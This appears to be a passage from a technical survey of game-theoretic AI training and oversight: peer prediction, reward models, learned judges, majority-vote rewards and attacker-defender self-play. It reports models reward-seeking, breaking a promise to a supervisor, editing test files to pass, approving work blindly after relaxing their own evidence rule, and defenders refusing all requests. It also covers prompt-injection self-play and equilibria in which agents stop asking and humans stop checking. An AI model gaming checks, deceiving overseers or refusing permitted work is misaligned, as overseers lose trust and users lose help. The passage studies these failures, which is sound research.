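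In their example, each grader sees the sum of two normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The graders share the first number, which represents the essay's quality, while the second is private error. Suppose the program rewards plain agreement and asks graders to say "high" when their sum is above 0.1. A grader that sees 0.11 should say "high", but there is only a 48 percent chance that the other grader's sum is above 0.1, so it says "low". Once graders like this one switch, the threshold is in effect higher, perhaps 0.13, and those just above it have the same reason to switch. The threshold keeps rising until every grader says "low" about every essay.

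A threshold of exactly 0 is an unstable equilibrium, since any small error pushes the threshold further from 0. The two constant equilibria are stable. Rewarding agreement therefore leads these graders to stop conveying information, even if they start out following the instructions almost perfectly.

Under some conditions, Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction reverses this, making the informative equilibrium stable and the constant ones unstable. In the example with normal distributions, a grader exactly at a threshold of 1 estimates a 34 percent chance that the other grader is above it. Only 24 percent of all reports are "high", so saying "high" earns a higher expected reward. Graders just below the threshold switch to "high", and the threshold falls until it reaches 0.

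The developer thus gets informative reports but can't choose the standard the graders apply. If it wanted "good" to describe only the best quarter of essays, the graders would drift back to calling half of them good. Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits for the determinant score that Chen and colleagues use, but they recover some control by having graders choose among three grades, such as low, medium and high, and converting these to two afterward.

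### Scoring answers with a much weaker model

Written answers to open questions rarely match word for word. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, handles them by having a third language model, called the expert, make the predictions. For each pair of participants, one is the source and the other the target:

1. Both participants answer the same question.
2. The expert gives the probability of the target's exact answer without seeing the source's answer.
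3. The expert gives this probability again after seeing the source's answer.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

If the source's answer raises the probability from 1 to 4 percent, for example, the source scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Every participant serves as source and target in turn, and the program adds up each participant's scores as a source. The method can also reward the expert for accurate predictions, although the experiments didn't do this.

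The theorem about the best-paid equilibrium assumes that all the models have the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, which needs many participants and experts drawn from the same population. It guarantees only that honesty is an approximate equilibrium, not that it is the best-paid one. The required numbers of participants and experts depend on the limits set on how strongly any answer can bear on another and how far the models' beliefs can differ. If both limits equal 1, there are four possible answers and the tolerance is 0.1, then 95 percent confidence requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts.

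The training experiment used four participants, all copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and one expert with only 135 million parameters. One participant was instructed to deceive. Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost. Training on a judge model's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

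This is good evidence that the scores favor true answers when most participants are honest. It is weaker evidence about which equilibrium training would reach, because the program had collected the pairs beforehand and the participants didn't adapt to one another's behavior.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest from deceptive answers. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Their explanation is that an expert that can't answer a question itself relies more on the source, so a misleading source hurts its predictions more and loses more points.

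Peer prediction doesn't beat a judge at every size. The table below shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
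| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer-prediction scores than wrong ones. The results also depended on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### Whether an expert that reads plain language prevents codes

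An inverted code can still work when the expert is a language model that interprets "yes" as yes, because the expert only has to predict the target's words. If two participants both say "no" whenever they believe "yes", the first "no" still helps the expert predict the second.

A fixed expert can even make lying score higher than honesty. Suppose it predicts that 80 percent of answers to a certain kind of question will be "yes". If the source says "yes", the expert's predicted chance of a "yes" from the target rises to 90 percent. If the source says "no", its predicted chance of a "no" rises from 20 to 60 percent. These predictions are exactly right for two honest participants, who score 0.11 on average. If both invert their answers, most pairs become "no" and "no", which scores ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, and their average rises to 0.69. Two participants who always say "no" score 1.10 every time,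 and neither can gain by switching alone. The expert plays the same role as Miller and colleagues' fixed forecasts, which also rewarded raters more for always saying "good".

An expert that adapts to the participants stops rewarding constant answers, because it learns to predict them before seeing the source's answer. It also learns to interpret inverted answers, so inverted and honest answers both earn 0.11. Qiu and colleagues' proof assumes such an expert. In their experiments, the expert's parameters stayed fixed, but its prompt included three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it could learn some of their habits.

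The expert also sees the question, which helps against codes based on irrelevant features. If it can work out that both participants will say "yes" whenever the question has an even number of words, the source's answer adds nothing. A very small expert depends on honest sources because it is weak, but for the same reason it would miss more complicated rules and reward answers that follow them as if they showed knowledge.

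Honesty still has some advantages when models answer in plain language. A question may have many wrong answers, so models that lie independently often tell different lies, while honest ones are more likely to agree. Inverting several hundred words of reasoning consistently is also harder than swapping two labels. Qiu and colleagues' tests with groups of four participants partly support this. When the expert had 7 billion parameters, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. When it had 360 million, a participant generally did better by being honest, even if the other three were deceptive. But the deceptive participants had only been told to give convincing false answers, and they had not trained together to find a code that earns reward.

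### When the designer knows what each model expects

Bergemann and colleagues replace the expert with a designer who already knows what each model believes about the other. In their example, the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In state 1, two models each see a private signal H. In state 0, one model sees H and the other, chosen with equal probability, sees L. The designer wants both models to take the action that matches the state, but both models always prefer action 1.

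If a model sees H, the probability that the other model also saw H is 2/3. If it sees L, the other model certainly saw H. The designer treats each model's report as the forecast that matches the reported signal, and scores that forecast against the other model's report. The score is twice the probability that the forecast gave to the other model's report, minus the sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities.

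| A model reports | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other model is honest, a model that saw H has an expected reward of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 for reporting H and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for reporting L. A model that saw L has an expected reward of 1 for reporting L and 7/9 for reporting H. The expected reward for honesty is 2/9 higher in both cases. The designer then tells both models to take action 1 if both reported H and action 0 otherwise. The reward cancels out their preference for action 1 and includes an unlimited penalty for disobeying.

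The designer must know the models' beliefs about each other and their preferences over actions. A model's beliefs about the others must also depend on the signal it saw, because otherwise the signal wouldn't affect which report scores best. Qiu and colleagues' method replaces this knowledge with the expert's estimates, so its accuracy depends on the expert.

The scoring also leaves a bad equilibrium, in which one model always reports H and the other always reports L. Against a constant L, reporting H earns 1/9 and reporting L earns −1. Against a constant H, reporting L earns 1 and reporting H earns 7/9. Neither model gains by changing its report, whatever it saw, and the designer always calls for action 0, which is wrong half the time. The model that always reports L earns 1, more than the 2/3 each model averages when both are honest, so honesty is not the highest-scoring equilibrium for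 both models, as it is in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme.

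## Reward models and learned judges

Peer prediction scores models against one another. A more common method scores them against a network trained to imitate human judgment. It has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The training program fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r.
3. A second model, the policy, writes new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it so that the scores rise.

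The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns scores into the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

A lead of one point means people choose the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points means they choose it 88 percent of the time. The formula reflects what people choose, whether or not they are right. If they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 73 percent of the time, the fitted model scores the wrong answer one point higher.

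The third step often includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the policy's original behavior. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use the standard solution to this problem. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(r/β).

### Different policies with the same reward

A frozen reward model doesn't change in response to the policy, so the training game has only one player, and the problem is several optima rather than several equilibria. The training objective determines the policy's behavior only on training prompts. One policy might do what people want, while another does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. If the grader rewards the intended behavior on every training prompt, the two policies can behave identically on those prompts but differ when the grader is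 absent or mistaken.

The formula doesn't favor either policy, because two answers with equal scores keep the same relative odds as in the original model. Which policy emerges therefore depends on where training starts and on how learning on one prompt changes behavior on others.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of what training favors in practice. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style, such as compact list expressions, while users prefer explicit loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set describes how AI models behave. They measured reward-seeking by how much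 more often the first copy writes in the compact style than the second.

Using opposed preferences matters because a model that learns only what the grader wants might infer that users want the same thing. In early tests with one set of preferences at a time, Højmark and colleagues couldn't distinguish models they had trained to please different parties. With opposed preferences, the method identified the party a model was trained to please in most tests, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations.

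They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader more over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

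| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it was given any documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

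Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of two open models that edited test files to pass coding tasks. The average gap in favor of the grader on the list-or-loop choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These results show that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but they don't show which of two equally rewarded policies it favors. Redwood's models earned more reward by cheating, and some of o3's graders may also have rewarded pleasing them more than doing the task as intended. The o3 evidence also comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it.

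*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to suggest when reward-seeking would become dominant. In a single environment, reasoning about the grader spreads if it initially earns more reward than task-specific habits, or if the policy gets better at it quickly enough to catch up. If what the policy learns about pleasing graders transfers better between environments than its task-specific habits, more varied training also favors reward-seeking, even if the policy could eventually earn full reward without it. The mathematical model makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that getting better at the task itself doesn't help a reward-seeker.

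A trait can also spread without affecting reward. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), such a trait became more common when it tended to occur in high-quality actions, and rarer when it tended to occur in poor ones. Training may also select among more than two kinds of policy, since Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

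### When the judge learns too

Developers can freeze the judge, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but the policy may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Updating the judge during training makes it a second player, so the outcome also depends on how the judge is rewarded.

Suppose a policy can either answer correctly, which lowers its payoff by 0.2 because of the extra work, or take a shortcut that produces a wrong answer. The policy and the judge each receive 1 when the judge accepts the answer, perhaps because one network plays both roles and they share a score. The table lists the policy's payoff first.

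| | Judge accepts only correct answers | Judge accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Policy answers correctly | 0.8, 1 | 0.8, 1 |
| Policy takes the shortcut | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one equilibrium, the policy is careful and the judge is strict. In another, the policy takes shortcuts and the judge accepts them. The policy gets more reward in the bad equilibrium, which is also easier to reach because accepting everything never lowers the judge's reward and raises it whenever the policy takes a shortcut.

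The developer can remove the bad equilibrium by changing the judge's reward. Suppose the developer determines whether each answer in a random sample is correct, and rewards the judge only for correct verdicts on that sample. If the policy ever takes shortcuts, the judge now gets more reward by being strict than by accepting everything. But when the judge is strict, the policy gets more reward by answering correctly. The policy therefore answers correctly in every equilibrium, however small the sample. If the judge also kept its reward of 1 for accepting each unchecked answer, the developer would have to check more than half of all answers.

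Once the policy stops taking shortcuts, though, the judge gets the same reward whether it is strict or accepts everything. If it drifts into accepting everything more than 80 percent of the time, shortcuts again increase the policy's reward. Including known wrong answers in the judge's sample prevents this.

This example also assumes that the judge can recognize a shortcut without effort. *PROVE* (2026) considers agents that can approve work without looking at any evidence. Blind approval earns 10p points on average and blind rejection earns 10(1 − p), where p is the chance that the work is correct, so approval is better whenever p is above one half. If p is 0.9, blind approval earns 9 points out of 10, so examining the evidence can add at most 1. As the policy improves, p rises and the judge gains less from checking the work.

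An extra penalty for approving wrong work raises the value of p above which blind approval is worthwhile. With a penalty of 20 points, that threshold is 75 percent. But p varies between tasks and changes during training, so no fixed penalty suits every case. A large penalty also makes rewards very noisy. *PROVE* instead trains agents with rewards based on verified evidence. Its experiments also show that agents can learn to approve blindly from feedback during a long task, without any change to their parameters. Of 100 agents built on the Qwen3.6 model, 98 wrote themselves a note relaxing the evidence rule before they first broke it, according to a judge model's labels.

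### Majority votes as rewards

A model can also judge its own answers by voting. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model answers each question several times, and every attempt that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. If all attempts agree, each earns full reward, whether the answer is right or wrong.

He and colleagues give a formula for how this agreement develops, in which each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1, the most common answer is wrong and has a 40 percent share, and the policy fully adjusts to each vote before the next one, that answer's share rises to 64, 83 and then 93 percent. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. As long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 1, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves.

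In He and colleagues' experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 17,000 math problems at first improved as much when rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers as when rewarded for matching the true answers. Later, its answers agreed with one another more and more while its accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell. Tuning delayed this collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports similar failures in other models. The one model that stayed stable with majority votes had been specialized for mathematics.

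The method helps even though it reinforces whatever answer the model already favors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by how training combines many problems. Each update adds up the adjustments from a batch of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. Adjustments from wrong votes mostly cancel out when they point in unrelated directions, while those from correct votes tend to point in a shared direction.

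One test compared updates from true labels with updates from corrupted ones and scored how closely their directions matched. A score of 1 means the two point the same way on average, a score near 0 means their directions are almost unrelated, and a negative score means the corrupted update points at least partly away from the true one.

| Labels | Share of wrong rewards | Agreement with true labels |
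|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| Errors that depend on answer length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Errors that depend on answer length | 31% | −0.13 |

The pattern of errors matters more than their number. Unrelated mistakes do little harm, but a mistake that follows one rule across many problems, such as a code shared by two reporters, shifts the model's overall behavior.

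True labels still worked better over 20 steps of training. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, by 24 points, compared with 26 for true labels. It raised the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers by only 3 points, compared with 10 for true labels. Voting mainly made the model more consistent in giving answers it already favored. The runs were too short to test whether small shared errors build up into the collapse that He and colleagues saw.

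He and colleagues found two ways to prevent collapse, one of which was to train on very few problems. The model stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The small sets worked even when nearly all the initial votes were wrong, and accuracy on other problems still improved. This is somewhat surprising, because Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same problems. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes the few wrong answers without changing much elsewhere.

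The other was to use tasks where answers are easy to check. The model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as combining given numbers to reach a target, and then judged its own solutions. Its judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. The share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the model trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent accuracy to more than 80 percent. The reward alone can't explain this, because a judge that called every solution correct would have given full reward. The model's ability to check the arithmetic and follow the instruction to do so seems to have helped. The version without instruction training succeeded with only one of two judging prompts.

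### Raters who report strategically

The people who compare answers may also be players in the training game. A rater who cares how the final policy behaves may move it closer to what they want by lying about their preferences.

Suppose three raters judge how formal a model's answers should be. Each extra point of formality raises an answer's score by 1 for one rater and lowers it by 1 for the other two. If the developer averages these weights, the result is −1/3, so the policy learns to be informal. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater who likes formality would honestly choose the more formal of two answers one point apart in formality 73 percent of the time. If this rater chooses it 99 percent of the time instead, their weight appears to be about 5, which raises the average to about 1, and the policy learns to be formal.

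Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one rater who lies strategically can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. They call a method strategyproof if honest reporting is at least as good for each rater as any lie, whatever the others report. Without further assumptions, no strategyproof method with k raters can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

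They avoid this limit by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature of its answers, such as formality and length, independently. For each feature, their method takes the median of the raters' weights, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. In the example, the median weight is −1 whether or not the third rater exaggerates, so the rater gains nothing by lying. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If the third rater's true weight were 5, formal answers would satisfy the three raters more in total, but the policy would still answer informally.

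With limited data, the method is only approximately strategyproof. When each rater makes four times as many comparisons, the most a rater can gain by lying falls by about half. Under further assumptions, the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons both grow. Other schemes pay raters to make honesty worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical.

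Strategyproofness still doesn't exclude every bad equilibrium. If all three raters want formal answers but report that they want informal ones, no rater can change the median alone, so the shared lie is an equilibrium. People might well report honestly anyway, because honesty never leaves a rater worse off. But AI raters trained on the result would get no signal to move away from the lie.

### Assistance games and conventions

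The conflicts so far arise because the players' rewards differ from what the developer wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced what are now called assistance games, which remove that difference. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from the person's behavior.

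Even when a person and a robot share a goal, they need a convention for communicating. Suppose the person wants coffee on 70 percent of mornings and tea on the rest, and can put out either a mug or a glass as a signal. Both get a reward of 1 if the robot makes the right drink. The table shows their average reward.

| | Robot takes mug to mean coffee | Robot takes mug to mean tea | Robot always makes coffee |
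|---|---|---|---|
| Person uses mug for coffee | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Person uses mug for tea | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Person always puts out the mug | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Either code is an equilibrium if both players use it, and either produces the right drink every time. Reversing the code does no harm here, unlike in the matching game, because the reward depends on the drink, not the signal. But the game also has an uninformative equilibrium in which the person always puts out the mug and the robot always makes coffee. Neither player can improve on the resulting reward of 0.7 by changing strategy alone.

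Even the good equilibria can fail when the robot meets a new person. A robot that trained with a simulated person who uses the mug for tea would earn 0 with a real person who uses it for coffee. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) calls two conventions incompatible when mixing them doesn't give an equilibrium. It proposes training the robot partly on examples of how a group already behaves, which makes training more likely to end in that group's convention.

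*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) generates a varied set of conventions and trains a model to work with all of them. When tested with people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, this model scored higher than one trained only with copies of itself. Training on varied conventions makes the model more likely to adapt to a new partner, but people may still use a convention outside the set.

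### What it takes to exclude the bad outcomes

Some of these designs can guarantee the intended behavior in every equilibrium, or in every optimum if there is only one player. The conditions below also require training to find each player's best strategy, since small updates may not reach it.

| Design | Condition for a guarantee |
|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Only intended answers get the top score, including on prompts the policy meets after training, and no penalty holds the policy near its original behavior |
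| Judge that learns | The judge earns reward only for correct verdicts on randomly checked answers, can recognize errors at no cost, and can't tell which answers the developer will check |
| Majority vote | None from voting alone, because any unanimous answer earns full reward |
| Median of raters' preferences | Raters never choose a lie that can't help them and might hurt them, and each has made enough comparisons |
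| Assistance game | The person keeps to a fixed code that distinguishes everything they might want, and the robot trains with that code |

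## Self-play as oversight

In self-play, a model trains against an opponent, often a copy of itself, that improves along with it, so the developer doesn't have to keep supplying harder tests. Researchers have used this approach to fit models to human preferences and to make them resist harmful requests. A cooperative version trains an agent and its supervisor to agree on when the agent should ask before acting.

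### Contests for a rater's preference

A reward model gives each answer its own score, so it can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose training on comparisons directly. Two policies, π and π′, answer the same prompt, and a network trained on human comparisons estimates which answer people would prefer. The first policy's payoff is

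P(π ≻ π′) = the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers π's answer to π′'s.

The second policy's payoff is 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The two payoffs add up to 1, so results about zero-sum games apply. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

In one of their examples, three raters each have a consistent ranking of three answers, but together they produce a cycle:

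| Rater | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, A, B |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | A, B, C |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A policy that always gives the same answer therefore loses two thirds of its contests against some rival. If it gives each answer a third of the time, any rival answer wins with probability (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2, so this mixture is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. It is a reasonable compromise on a matter of taste, but on a factual question where only one of the three answers is right, it is wrong two thirds of the time.

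Other preferences produce many equilibria. Suppose raters can't tell a right answer from a subtly wrong one and choose each half the time. Every mixture of the two then wins half its contests, so every pair of mixtures is an equilibrium, as in a debate where honesty has no advantage. Munos and colleagues remove the extra equilibria with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, such as the model's original behavior:

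P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ).

KL measures how much a policy differs from μ, and τ sets the size of the penalty. This game provably has exactly one equilibrium. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends the result to multi-turn conversations.

The equilibrium is unique because a blend of two different policies has their average win rate but less than their average penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the payoff as strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other. If two different policies π₁ and π₂ were both equilibrium strategies, each would earn ½ against π₁, because equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable. A policy halfway between them would then earn more than ½ against π₁, which is impossible if π₁ is an equilibrium strategy.

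A unique equilibrium can still be untruthful. When raters can't tell the two answers apart, the only equilibrium is the reference policy, including its mistakes. When raters prefer the wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely. Suppose they again choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73 percent of the time, and the reference policy gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The equilibrium follows the same formula as the best policy against a reward model, with an answer's chance of winning in place of its score. The wrong answer's chance of winning is always 0.23 higher than the right one's, so training multiplies its odds by e^(0.23/τ).

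| Penalty τ | Wrong answers at the only equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 92% |
| No penalty | 100% |

A larger penalty limits the damage but also limits what the policy can learn when the raters are right. The guarantee covers only prompts that can occur in training. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a similar exception for prompts of zero probability. That paper and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) keep the penalized game and measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by how much a player could gain by deviating. A developer can use this measure to check whether training has solved the game, but not whether the raters were right.

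Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarizing text, using the large language model PaLM 2 to choose between summaries. The best version trained against a blend of its current and original policies. In 60 percent of comparisons, PaLM 2 preferred this version's summaries to those of a policy trained on a reward model. Plain self-play won only 49 percent. Munos and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show which method is better, because the results also depend on the quality of the preference model and the reward model.

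### Attackers and defenders

Self-play can also pit an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, against a defender, which tries to answer safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model for both roles. In the paper's theory, a reward model scores an unsafe answer −1 and a safe one between 0 and 1. The defender tries to raise this score and the attacker tries to lower it.

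Their theorem concerns any Nash equilibrium (π_A, π_D) of this game, where π_A is the attacker's strategy and π_D(y) is the defender's answer to prompt y. It states that

r(y, π_D(y)) ≥ 0 for every prompt y,

where r is the reward model's score. In other words, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The theorem assumes that a refusal never scores below 0.

The proof supposes that the defender's answer to some prompt is unsafe. The attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's score at −1 or lower, so the defender's equilibrium score can't be higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it wasn't playing its best reply. This argument uses only the definition of equilibrium, so it covers every Nash equilibrium, including those in which the attacker never sends the dangerous prompt. An answer counts as "safe" here if the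 reward model scores it as safe.

However, the proof assumes that the defender always answers a given prompt in the same way, while language models usually sample their answers at random. Suppose no answer to prompt 1 scores above 0, while prompt 2 has a helpful safe answer that scores 1 and a harmful one that scores −1. The attacker always sends prompt 1, which the defender refuses for a score of 0. If the defender received prompt 2, it would give the harmful answer half the time and the safe one otherwise, for an average score of 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to prompt 2, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to a prompt it never receives, so this is a Nash equilibrium with an unsafe defender. For defenders that randomize, the theorem guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0.

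*MAGIC* (2026) uses subgame-perfect equilibrium instead. This rules out the example, because the defender would give prompt 2 the answer that scores 1 even if the attacker never sent that prompt.

### Refusing everything

A safe defender can also be useless. If the attacker always sends a prompt on which nothing scores better than a refusal, a defender that refuses every request is playing an equilibrium strategy. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by basing half of the prompts on harmless requests. The attacker rewrites some of these to look suspicious, and earns extra reward if they remain harmless. The defender gains or loses reward for whether its answer is harmful and for whether it was right to refuse. If each part is worth 1 point, its scores are:

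| | Refuses | Answers safely | Answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, refusing everything earns 1 point on average, while a defender that can tell them apart earns 2. But if the attacker disguises requests so well that the defender can't tell them apart, refusing still earns 1, and complying fully with every request earns 0. No reply then does better than refusal, though a partial answer that is safe either way does equally well.

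The attacker's extra reward makes the game no longer exactly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat such extra rewards as limits on the strategies each player may use, and state that the theorem still applies. But one limit forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, and the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. To repair the proof, they would have to assume that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt.

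Self-play made all five models that Liu and colleagues trained safer on most tests. The results for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks from the WildJailbreak collection | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| Successful single-message attacks that adapt to the model | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| Successful attacks spread over several messages | 76% | 66% |
| Harmless requests answered, on the XSTest benchmark | 95.6% | 96.3% |

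When the same model was trained only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks, 50.5 percent of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded, so the adaptive opponent helped. But by the end of self-play training, the defender was succeeding against its own attacker nearly 100 percent of the time. If the reward classifier also counts the remaining WildJailbreak failures as harmful, an attacker could have gained by sending those prompts, and training had not reached a Nash equilibrium. The defender had learned to beat the attacker it trained against, which is a much weaker result than the one the theorem describes.

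Excessive refusal also appeared in practice. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step that each player normally takes before it writes, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 52.8 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 93.6 percent when the step was included. The reward was the same in both cases, so the outcome depended on more than the incentives.

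Later work changes what the defender trains on and what it is rewarded for. *DACE* (2026) reports that attackers tend to settle on a few successful strategies while defenders forget earlier ones. It rewards the attacker for variety and retrains the defender on old attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) gives its highest safety score to a refusal or a safe redirection, so that score alone gives the defender no incentive to help with a harmless request that looks suspicious.

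*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI applied self-play on a much larger scale. The attacker tries to plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a search result. It trains against a varied group of defenders so that it doesn't just learn one model's quirks. A defender earns reward for resisting the attack and for completing its original task, so refusing to work is not a good strategy. OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, its most resistant model at the time. The attacker found working attacks against all the earlier GPT-5 models, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". This fits the view in the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) that such games are mainly useful for generating difficult test cases.

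### Acting or asking

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study a human supervisor and an agent whose interests largely coincide, unlike those of an attacker and a defender. At each step of a task, a pretrained system proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to act on it or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The proposed action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees. If both happen, the human can approve the action, replace it or shut the system down.

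Their main results assume a potential game. In such a game, a single function Φ captures every player's incentives: when one player changes its strategy alone, its payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each player's payoff V then splits into Φ and a remainder U that the player can't influence:

V_agent = Φ + U_agent(the human's strategy)

V_human = Φ + U_human(the agent's strategy).

In a task with many steps, this has to hold from every state the task can reach. Giving both players the same reward is the simplest way to ensure it, because Φ is then their shared payoff and both remainders are zero.

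The local alignment theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting in one state. It assumes that the switch doesn't reduce U_human, which means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under this assumption, if the switch doesn't lower the agent's payoff, it doesn't lower the human's either. This is because the agent's payoff changes by the same amount as Φ, so Φ doesn't fall. The human's payoff changes by the change in Φ plus the change in U_human, and neither is negative.

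The theorem's guarantee is limited because it holds the human's behavior fixed. If the human never oversees, asking takes effort and changes nothing, so both players benefit when the agent stops asking. Overman and Bayati also prove that the human's payoff never falls during a series of such changes, but the series can end with an agent that never asks and a human who never checks.

### An equilibrium in which nobody checks

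One of their test cases shows how this can happen even with fully shared rewards. A user tells an assistant to unlock the door for party guests but doesn't say when their access should end. Acting without a check has a 75 percent chance of causing harm worth −40 points, for an expected loss of 30. Asking and overseeing cost 3 points each. Leaving aside the reward for finishing the task, both players receive:

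| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −30 | −33 |
| Agent asks | −33 | −6 |

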